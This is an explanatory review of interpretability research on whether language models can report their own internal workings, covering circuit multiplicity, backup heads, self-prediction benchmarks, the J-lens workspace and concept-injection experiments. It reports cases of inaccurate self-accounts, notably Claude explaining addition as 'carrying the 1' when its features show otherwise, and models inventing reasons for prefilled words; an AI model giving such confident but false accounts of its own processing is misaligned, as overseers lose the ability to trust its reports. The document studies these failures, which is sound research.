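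Two different circuits might still do the same thing in slightly different ways. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, think this is common. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" and later sees "A B C" should produce "D". Some circuits came from text with common tokens and others from text with rare ones. Connections that appeared only in the rare-token circuits also helped with common tokens, and vice versa, so the circuits were less specialised than they looked. A shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. They conclude that the method used to find circuits picks somewhat arbitrarily among equivalent sets of connections.

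Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that the circuit identified for a task can depend on the analyst's choices, such as how to disable a component and how to score the outcome. All the settings came from published software. For GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John task, 7,561 combinations of settings produced a circuit, and Mahale turned each circuit into a short standard description. The descriptions differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common description was of a widely spread circuit in the early layers, and the next most common was of a small circuit in the late layers. Some of the differences were only in the circuit's size. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed in whether the early, middle or late layers mattered most, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits also behaved differently when Mahale tested them, so they weren't all the same mechanism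 described in different words.

The two results don't strictly conflict, since Makou and colleagues kept their method fixed and changed the text, while Mahale changed the method. Mahale studied only one model and one task. A model could correctly report that it had copied by looking for an earlier occurrence of the same sequence, even if no single list of connections was the right one.

### Backup components

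GPT-2 has three attention heads that help copy the name "Mary" to the end of a sentence, where the model needs it. The model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing these eight along with the original three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

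*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such compensation for many heads in later layers, but removing those heads usually still changes the output slightly.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup component can look identical to an irrelevant one while the main components are working. The two can have the same activations, and removing either one alone can have no effect. A model that only monitored its normal processing could therefore be unable to tell them apart. It would need to disable its main components and see what happened, or work out the answer from its weights.

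Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups are usually dormant. They found neurons that constantly push *against* the model's true-or-false verdict, in proportion to the signal from the main neurons. When researchers weaken that signal, the opposition weakens too and can eventually turn into support. The neuron is following the same rule throughout, though it can look like a backup switching on. The responses they measured formed roughly straight lines, whereas the response of a component that switched on should stay flat and then rise at some point. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others, typically to within 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 components and directions they examined downstream of the main neurons, 68 responded reliably in this way, and 52 of those pushed against the main signal.

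In GPT-2's Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten testable heads also behaved like counterweights. If most backups work like this, they leave traces during normal processing that a model could in principle detect without switching anything off.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) raises the question of whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the ones that compensate when it is removed. The answer depends on whether "responsible" means that a component was active, made a difference, or would appear in a good explanation.

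A system with a log of its own activations could look up whether a component was active, and its report would be either right or wrong. But the answer may not be very informative. Every attention head computes something for every token, so a useful report would have to identify the heads that contributed most. A list of active weights or hardware bits would be even less useful, because nearly all the weights take part in processing every token.

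Whether a component made a difference depends on what it is compared with. Setting Yavuz's 12 neurons to zero made a difference, but replacing their activations with those from another question made almost none. The heads that copy "Mary" make little difference if their backups are working and a large one if they aren't. An experiment can settle the question once someone has chosen the comparison and the output to measure. The statement "head 11 in layer 20 produced the danger state" is therefore incomplete. A testable version would be that the danger state disappears when the head's output is replaced with its output from the "late January" letter. A self-tracing model's report could be right or wrong about this, and the correct answer might also be that replacing one head's output would not be enough.

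Whether a component belongs in a good explanation depends partly on the explanation's purpose, and several explanations can be equally good. Yavuz asked three small models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (the answer is Scar). Yavuz then set 12 neurons to the activations they had when the models were asked only who the main character is, and the models answered "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons and found that four could be enough to make one model prefer "Simba", while the other two models needed at least seven or eight.

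For many of the other questions Yavuz tried, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer on their own. This happened mostly when the model had been less sure of the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. Naming one group would explain the answer no better than naming the other. Méloux and colleagues note that this needn't be a problem for someone who only wants to predict or control the model. A researcher checking a model's self-report should therefore accept any group that passes the test, including one the researcher hadn't found. The model would still be wrong if it named neurons in no such group.

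Reports about heads or small groups of neurons are therefore the most promising, provided they include the comparison. A report about a feature, such as "danger was present", can also be right or wrong, but it doesn't identify the component responsible. An accurate report about a single neuron will often be that it contributed a little, along with a few hundred others.

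## Do language models know how they reached an answer?

A model could describe its own thinking correctly by listing the steps it took, as a person might explain how they did a sum, without naming the parts that carried them out. This should be easier than naming components, because people often write about the steps of a calculation and almost never about attention heads. In at least one simple case, researchers have compared a model's description of its steps with the steps they found inside it.

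### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. The researchers found two parallel paths for 36 + 59.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features that stand for adding something near 57 activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which in turn activates one for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit exactly. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table gives a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

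This method doesn't involve carrying a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They checked that the model had used the same kinds of features in this conversation as when given only the sum. The explanation is partly right, since the model did look up 6 + 9, but the researchers found nothing that matched the rest.

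The researchers could have missed something. They estimate that attribution graphs give a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does. But they also tested the addition-table feature by interfering with it. The same feature is active when Claude fills in the year, 1995, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and its last digit again depends on 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998.

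Other methods of addition differ just as much from the schoolbook one. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes an addition module that solves several smaller problems at once. For 6 + 8, it calculates the remainders when the sum is divided by several numbers, including 2, 5 and 10, which give remainders of 0, 4 and 4.

### Why the model describes carrying

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because a model learns to add and learns to explain addition through different processes. Training on the text "36 + 59 = 95" adjusts the weights to make "95" more likely, and any internal method that produces "95" will do. Training on a person's explanation of a sum makes the words of that explanation more likely, and people usually explain sums by describing how they carry the one.

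Nobody could have described the network's own method in that text, because the method didn't exist yet. Ordinary training also doesn't compare the model's explanations with its features. Training would probably have discouraged the model from describing its two paths, since hardly anyone explains a sum that way.

The model may still have had the information it needed to give a true explanation. Attention heads could in principle have carried a signal meaning "the sum is near 92" forward to the tokens where the model was writing its explanation. The model would then have lacked only a learned connection between that signal and the right words. The case shows that this model didn't report its method, but not whether another model could learn to.

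One sum in one older model is also weak evidence about language models in general. Other tests of self-knowledge cover many more questions and models, but they mostly concern things that are easier to check than a model's internal steps.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might predict the second character of its answer to a prompt, and the researchers would then give it the prompt and check. They first trained each model to make such predictions using records of its own behaviour. They also trained other models to predict that model's behaviour from the same records.

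The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. A Llama model with 70 billion weights predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself moved towards the new behaviour, although they had not retrained it to predict itself. The advantage did not extend to harder cases, such as predicting features of a long story.

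This is evidence only of privileged access to behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggested that a model may run part of the computation it would use to answer the prompt, then extract the property it was asked to predict. That would reveal the answer but not how the model reached it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could correctly predict that it would answer 95 and still incorrectly report that it carries the 1.

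Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, distinguish "policy introspection", which is knowledge of what one will do, from "mechanistic introspection", which is knowledge that involves one's weights, activations or circuits. (π is the usual symbol in machine learning for a policy, the rule that determines how a system acts.) Their benchmark tests only policy introspection. They describe mechanistic introspection as very limited even in large models and leave it for later work.

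The benchmark has four tasks, which models must do without writing out any reasoning:

- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of their own reply to a prompt
- predict which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through
- identify which of five wordings of a question led to a given reply of theirs
- write clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of themselves to guess

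Llama 3.3 70B did best on the first task, with 60.4%. On the question-wording task, where guessing would give 20%, scores ranged from about 36% to 61%. Nearly every model scored above 90% with the clues, so that task is little help in telling the models apart. Overall, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. A gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage (p = 0.021). The comparison is weaker than the one in *Looking Inward*, though, because the other models weren't trained on the behaviour they were predicting.

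Two further experiments suggest how a model can predict itself without examining its own workings. In one, Naphade and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to respond to 500 questions with arbitrary words from a list of 50. They then asked it what its first word would be if it were given one of those questions. The model could give the right word, although its training had included no questions of this kind. Asking about the answer apparently triggered the same association as the original question.

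The other experiment used the ethical dilemmas. When a larger Qwen model predicted its eventual choice, one of its late layers spread its attention more widely over the text than when the model simply chose. Copying the wider pattern into the ordinary run reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. If so, the model is quickly imitating its reasoning, which is a good way to guess the outcome but doesn't involve inspecting the process.

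### Reporting a preference or a setting

*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, looked more closely at how models reach their answers. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between pairs of options, such as two flats, on behalf of various characters. They gave each character random weightings for features such as natural light and quiet surroundings, but the training examples showed only the choices. They then asked the models how much weight each feature had carried. The reported weightings had a correlation of about 0.5 with the ones the models were actually using, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After the models were trained to report some of their weightings accurately, the correlation for others rose to about 0.75.

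Because the weightings were random, the models couldn't have taken them from human writing, as Claude could have done with its explanation of carrying. The reports therefore contain information about what drove the choices, but they describe only a learned preference. A model that correctly reports that quiet counts twice as much as light has not described how it compares two flats, let alone which components do it. It may have learned that a certain character likes quiet, and used this both to choose and to answer the question.

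An outsider who saw enough of the models' choices could work out their weightings as well as the models did, or better. Plunkett and colleagues found the actual weightings by fitting a formula to those choices. The models had a shortcut, since they did not need a list of their choices in front of them. It is hard to say whether the shortcut was good enough to meet Song and colleagues' strict definition of introspection, because nobody has compared it with an outsider using the same amount of computation.

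The models in Song and colleagues' temperature test had no advantage over outsiders. This is to be expected, because the software applies the temperature after the last layer, so the setting never enters the network. A model can detect only the setting's effects, such as a run of tokens to which it had given low scores. Its stored activations may contain traces of those scores, which might help it detect the effects better than an outsider could, but the models showed no sign of using such traces. Because temperature belongs to the surrounding software, failing to detect it is weak evidence about a model's access to its inner processes.

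### How the J-lens finds reportable states

These tests don't explain why a model can report some of its states and not others. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an answer in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues took the residual stream at one token in layer ℓ and calculated how a tiny change there would affect the residual stream in the last layer, at that token and at every later one. They averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

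*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t, for all *t′* ≥ *t*

Here *h*_ℓ,t is the list of activations at token *t* in layer ℓ, and *h*_final,t′ is the list at the same or a later token in the last layer. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one text. In a story about a stadium, many states might make "rugby" more likely. But if a state does so on average over a thousand unrelated texts, the model can probably express it as "rugby" generally.

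To read a list of activations, the researchers multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns a list into a score for each token:

scores = *W*_U · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ)

The function "norm" rescales the list, and *W*_U is the grid of weights that the model itself uses to score tokens. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout. The readout might contain "spider" even if that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

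The method gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in each layer. Usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all the patterns that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions in positive amounts. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a model's activations. Its contents are meaningful only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end.

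The neurons active in the J-space also take part in patterns outside the J-space, so a readout of "spider" doesn't identify any component.

### What a model can report and hold in mind

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high in the readout just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

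The researchers also tested whether a state outside the J-space could affect the answer just as much. Without using the J-lens, they obtained a pattern for each concept by recording the model's activations when it was about to talk about that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each pattern into the part inside the J-space, which typically made up only 6% to 7% of its variation, and the rest. They then scaled the two parts to equal strength and repeated the swaps. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. The 5% fell to zero when they also held the J-space readings for the concept fixed. The result was similar when they planted concepts in the model's activations and asked it what it noticed.

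The model can also change the contents of its J-space when asked. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and "orange" appeared in the readouts. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared in the readouts of some layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such instructions, these words almost never appeared. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction.

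Some of these contents are steps in the model's reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to spiders to 8. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer to 6. In 70% of such swaps across 50 questions of this kind, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new word. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readouts showed 21, 42 and 49 in the order the calculation requires.

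### Processing that bypasses the J-space

Models also use information that doesn't pass through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

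Another experiment used passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a passage, a model has to keep track of how many characters a line contains so that it can break the next one in the right place. The researchers gave the model three tasks with the same passage. In each, they then changed any number in the forties in the J-space to the matching number in the sixties:

| Task | Numbers in the readouts | Normal result | Result after the change |
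|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks in about the right place | Line breaks in the same place |
| Give the number of characters per line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The pattern held across 11 passages. The model uses the line length in all three tasks, but the length enters the J-space only when the question requires it. Because some states outside the J-space become reportable when a question requires it, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes such states as "less reportable" rather than impossible to report.

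The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. After the most extensive removal, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with several steps fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text and had less need to hold them internally.

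### Is it really a workspace?

The word "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. The theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes separately and unconsciously, and that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues think the J-space has a similar function, though they take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic published responses from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

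The result may be built into the method. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on what a model writes, so we should expect them to affect its reports, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The results on reasoning are harder to explain this way, because the definition doesn't require the hidden step from webs to legs to pass through directions linked to words. But Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, philosophers and researchers who mostly work at Eleos AI Research, point out that selecting for influence on later text may also favour states with broad influence inside the model, even if those states have little else in common.

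They accept that some states are especially available for reasoning and report, but they are less sure that these states form a single system, with shared mechanisms that control what information enters and where it goes. States useful for arithmetic might become reportable through a different mechanism from states useful for fiction. Finding the mechanism that lets information into the J-space would help settle this question, but Gurnee and colleagues have not found it.

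The J-lens also misses some concepts, because it has one direction per token and many concepts have no single-token name. For example, "prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A model may therefore be able to report, in several words, a state that seems to lie outside the J-space. This weakens the claim that the other nine-tenths of the activity is hard to report, although the experiments with the split patterns still support it for the concepts they covered.

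The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, are more enthusiastic, but they also note differences from the brain. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate and sustain themselves, whereas a transformer processes each token in one pass from the first layer to the last.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an imperfect view of it, but offers no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. That comparison matters less to the question of self-knowledge than whether such a working memory exists and what it contains.

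### Contents without procedures

Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens firmly in the first group. It can show that a model has reached 21, but not how it got there from 4 + 17. If a model's reports depend on much the same states that the J-lens reads, they should have the same limitation, as Dennett's printing routine did. Later parts of the network need the number 21 to continue the calculation, but they don't need a record of the features that produced it.

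But the line between contents and procedures depends on the level of detail. A model that could report passing through 21, 42 and 49 would have given a fair outline of its procedure. The readouts also contain words for the activity, such as "arithmetic" and "math", which appeared in the earlier layers while the model was working out 3² − 2. So the J-space may well contain enough information for a true account of the main stages of a long calculation, even if how each stage works remains hidden.

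It is uncertain whether this explains the addition case. Dehaene and Naccache connect the two, and compare Claude's account of carrying with the fictitious explanations people sometimes give of their own thinking, but they say there is not yet enough evidence. The addition study used Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the J-space experiments used later models and did not examine how they explain a sum like 36 + 59. Small numbers were also among the concepts that responded worst to swaps. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the models handle small numbers outside the J-space or whether the J-lens has the wrong directions for them.

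Even if the two paths lie outside the J-space, that would explain only why the model failed to describe them, not why it gave a confident story about carrying instead of answering that it didn't know. Explaining the story still requires the human explanations in the training text.

In the line-length experiment, a question about line length can bring the length into the J-space, but "How did you get that?" doesn't bring in "the sum is near 92". One possible reason is that the length of a line is a fact about the text, so training can favour answers that match it. Ordinary training doesn't check a model's account of its method against what the model did, because the expected answer is whatever a person would have written. This is a guess, but it could be tested by rewarding a model for explanations that match its measured features.

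Such training might produce a model that correctly reports adding two numbers by estimating the size of the sum and looking up its last digit. The report still wouldn't identify which components were involved, because different circuits could carry out the same two steps.

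## Can a model notice and name a state planted inside it?

To check Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, researchers first had to work out how it really did the sum, and their methods could have missed something. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the internal state themselves, so they know the right answer before they question the model. Lindsey introduced a method for this, called concept injection, and other researchers have spent a year repeating it, extending it and debating what it shows.

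### How concept injection works

Suppose an experimenter wants to plant the concept of bread. The experimenter gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply. Much of this list has nothing to do with bread, since the model is also representing the fact that someone has made a request. The experimenter therefore repeats the step with many other words, averages their lists and subtracts the average:

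*v*_bread = *a*_bread − average of *a* for other words

The result is the concept's vector, a list of numbers that should mostly represent bread. The experimenter then runs the model on an unrelated conversation and adds the vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, multiplied by a strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α · *v*_bread

In a simplified example, the residual stream has only three numbers. If the list for bread is (4, 1, 0) and the average is (1, 1, 2), subtracting the average gives the vector (3, 0, −2). At strength 2, the experimenter adds (6, 0, −4), which changes (2, 5, 1) to (8, 5, −3). Later layers process the new list as if the earlier layers had produced it, and the text of the conversation stays the same.

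In that conversation, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. After the model replies "Ok", the experimenter asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the model's answer.

Lindsey used another Claude model to grade the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise a model could write the word under the influence of the injection and then notice from its own text that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 did this when the injected concept was "amphitheaters". It denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and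 only then changed its answer.

### What Claude could detect and name

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released models never claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

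When the injection was weak, Opus 4.1 usually noticed nothing. When it was strong, the concept took over the reply. When the concept was "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At strengths in between, the model sometimes denied an injection that was plainly affecting it, as when it reported no injected thought for "ocean" but added that the ocean remained calm. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

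Adding a bread vector makes almost any model more likely to write "bread", so it is easier to explain why a model names the concept than why it answers "yes" when asked whether one was planted. The vector doesn't obviously make "yes" more likely, so the model apparently has to detect that its activations don't fit the conversation.

The model might have said "yes" only as an excuse to talk about bread. To test this, Lindsey told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept. It still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

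Lindsey also tried vectors with no known meaning. The model noticed no random vectors until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. At the right strength, it noticed when a concept's vector was subtracted about as often as when one was added. But the words it named after a subtraction, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made these words up, though it may really have detected the change.

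### Thoughts, text and words the model did not choose

An injected vector for "bread" might make the model process its input as if the word were there. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. In some runs the model had to say what word it was thinking about, and in others it had to copy the sentence exactly. All the Claude models did both well above chance, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best, so the injection had not replaced the text. But the result depended on the request's wording, and Opus did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

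Another experiment used prefilling, which means writing part of a model's reply for it. Lindsey asked the model what word a sentence brought to mind, filled in "bread" as its answer, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the bread vector while the model was reading the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. A vector for some other word had a much weaker effect, as did the bread vector when Lindsey injected it after the prefilled answer.

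So when the model judged whether it had meant to say "bread", it drew on stored activations from before the word appeared. This is the closest Lindsey's results come to tracing a thought to its source, because the model was distinguishing a word it had been about to produce from one someone else had supplied. But it showed no sign that it could identify which of its parts had produced the intention. The experiment worked best at a layer just over halfway through the model, and injections at the layer best for detection had little effect. Lindsey concludes that models probably have several narrow mechanisms for introspection and sees no evidence of a general one.

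### How Gemma detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open 62-layer model from Google. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and used transcoders to find the features that affected the model's answer.

By default, the model denies that a thought has been injected, because some features in its later layers push it towards answering "No". Macar and colleagues call these features gates, and they are most active when there is no injection. Other features, called evidence carriers, are in the layers just after the injection. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. When the gates are suppressed enough, the model can report the injected thought.

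Each evidence carrier responds to changes in a particular direction, so a single carrier couldn't do this job. For example, a feature for geological terms responds when the experimenter injects "granite". But hundreds of thousands of carriers together cover a great many directions, and their signals converge on the same gates. The most important gate, in layer 45, becomes less active whether the experimenter adds a concept vector or subtracts it, so a plot of its activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

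The researchers tested this account by changing the gates. During injections, they reset up to 200 gates to their values from runs without an injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied gate values from runs with an injection into runs without one. This made the model falsely report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

Naming the concept depends mostly on features other than the gates. Macar and colleagues tested naming separately by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought about something, then having the model fill in the concept. The model named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates reset.

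A base model, which has learned only to predict text, can't do the task. Gemma's base version claimed to detect a thought in about 42% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. According to the paper's summary, the circuit is absent from the base model, but the measurements show a much weaker version of the main gate's pattern.

The ability appears later in training. Macar and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from several stages of its training. After the model had learned to imitate example replies, it reported an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. In the next stage, it learned to prefer the better reply in each of many pairs. False alarms then fell to about zero, and the model detected a moderate share of real injections. The topic of the pairs hardly mattered, so the model didn't need examples of introspection. Macar and colleagues do not know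 why comparing replies had this effect.

Later training also seems to reduce detection. Chat models learn to refuse some requests, and a single direction in their activations strongly influences whether they refuse. When the researchers removed this direction from Gemma, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

Macar and colleagues had even more success with a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers that they trained on 400 concepts and added at one layer. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 75 points without causing any false alarms. They think it mainly brings out an ability the model already had, because the results followed much the same pattern across layers. But the model relied less on its main gate with the vector added, so the vector doesn't just strengthen the original circuit. The result doesn't show how far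 such training could go, but it does show that a low detection rate in an ordinary conversation is a poor guide to what a model can detect.

### Detection that does not reach the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that almost never reported injected concepts but was still affected by them. They injected the concepts during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about them, so any effect on the answer had to come from the stored activations.

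The model nearly always answered "no". The researchers then used the logit lens, a simpler method related to the J-lens, which applies the model's last step directly to the residual stream in an earlier layer. The injection had made "yes" more likely in the middle layers, but the later layers suppressed this effect. When the prompt included an accurate explanation of how a model might introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

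The explanation in the prompt didn't have to be accurate. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, the researchers' post about their work, reports similar shifts from prompts that were wrong, vague or full of poetic language about resonance and echoes. So the model probably didn't learn how to inspect itself from the prompt. Perhaps the prompts only made it more willing to answer "yes" when it had some internal evidence, since simply encouraging "yes" should have raised false alarms too.

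The researchers could also recover some information about which concept was planted, up to 1.66 bits. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts with certainty takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, so 1.66 bits is roughly like narrowing nine options down to three.

### Why the models keep guessing "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald doubt that models use this kind of information when they detect an injection. They tested 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one.

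"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had a vague idea of the concept they were given, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts it had been given.

Three further experiments separated detection from naming. In one, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" with the injected word, such as "Bread", before asking the question. This improved Qwen's ability to name the concept much more than its ability to detect the injection. Correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, while detection rose by no more than 11.4 points at any layer.

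In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. They also measured how soon Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones took up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. They conclude that the model first detects something unusual and then guesses what it is, and that a continuing injection sometimes pushes it towards the right word.

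Macar and colleagues' circuit fits this account rather well. Some evidence carriers are specific to a concept, but they all feed into the same gates, where the signal indicates little more than that something is different. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' result is the best evidence against it, because the model retained information about the content after the injection had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information may persist in the activations without being available to whatever mechanism detects the injection.

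However, a model may ordinarily report its thoughts because an active concept makes its own name more likely. In their J-space experiments, Gurnee and colleagues could change what a model reported thinking about by swapping one concept's pattern for another's. If reports do normally arise this way, a continuing injection that leads Qwen to write "bread" is using the normal route from a thought to a report, and the push towards the right word is not a mere side effect. Lindsey's criteria would not count such a report as introspective unless the model had also represented the state as a thought, but the injected content would still have reached the answer.

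In either case, these models' reports of an unusual state are more reliable than their descriptions of it. If a model outputs "I detect an injected thought about apples," a user has some reason to believe that a thought was injected, but less reason to believe that it was about apples.

### A push towards "yes"

Even the first half could be an accident, because an injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that this entirely explained apparent detection in Llama-3.1-8B. Macar and colleagues recount that Victor Godet had found something similar in a Mistral model, where injections had about the same effect on "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as on the question about injected thoughts. *Introspection or entropy?* also compares the introspection question with unrelated factual ones, and argues that current open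 models fail both of its conditions for introspection.

Lindsey ran the same kind of check on Opus 4.1, using questions the model normally answers with "no". The injections did not produce more "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald also found little sign of a general bias toward "yes" in their two large models, but they did find a bias when the question resembled the original. At many layers, the models were as likely to report that *another* model had received an injected thought as to report that they had received one themselves.

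Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where this didn't happen. At one such setting, Qwen still claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, which they take as evidence of real detection. The evidence is reasonable, but they chose the layers partly because the models did well there, and a good part of the raw detection rate at those layers may still come from bias.

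Macar and colleagues give a different argument against the idea that injection simply pushes the model towards "yes". If each number in an injected vector raised or lowered the score for "yes" by a fixed amount, reversing the vector would reverse its effect, so a vector and its opposite could never both favour "yes". They took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the result in both directions. The model detected both injections for 23.3% of the pairs. This rules out the simplest kind of push, but not the possibility that any large disturbance makes a model less sure of its denials. Checks with unrelated questions are better suited to excluding that.

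Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett raise the more general worry that an experimenter's intervention might cause both an internal state and a true report of it, without the state causing the report. They call this causal bypassing, and Macar and colleagues also describe it. Morris and Plunkett think this objection applies least to the detection part of the experiment, because a vector for bread has no direct connection with the idea of having received an injection.

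### Unusual thoughts or unusual text?

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for a test of introspection. The model's report must contain information about its internal states that the input alone doesn't provide. The report must also come from a representation *of* those states, such as "my normal representation was altered", and not just from the altered state. They argue that existing experiments often fail to establish the first condition, and that even good results don't settle the second, because simpler processing could produce the same answers.

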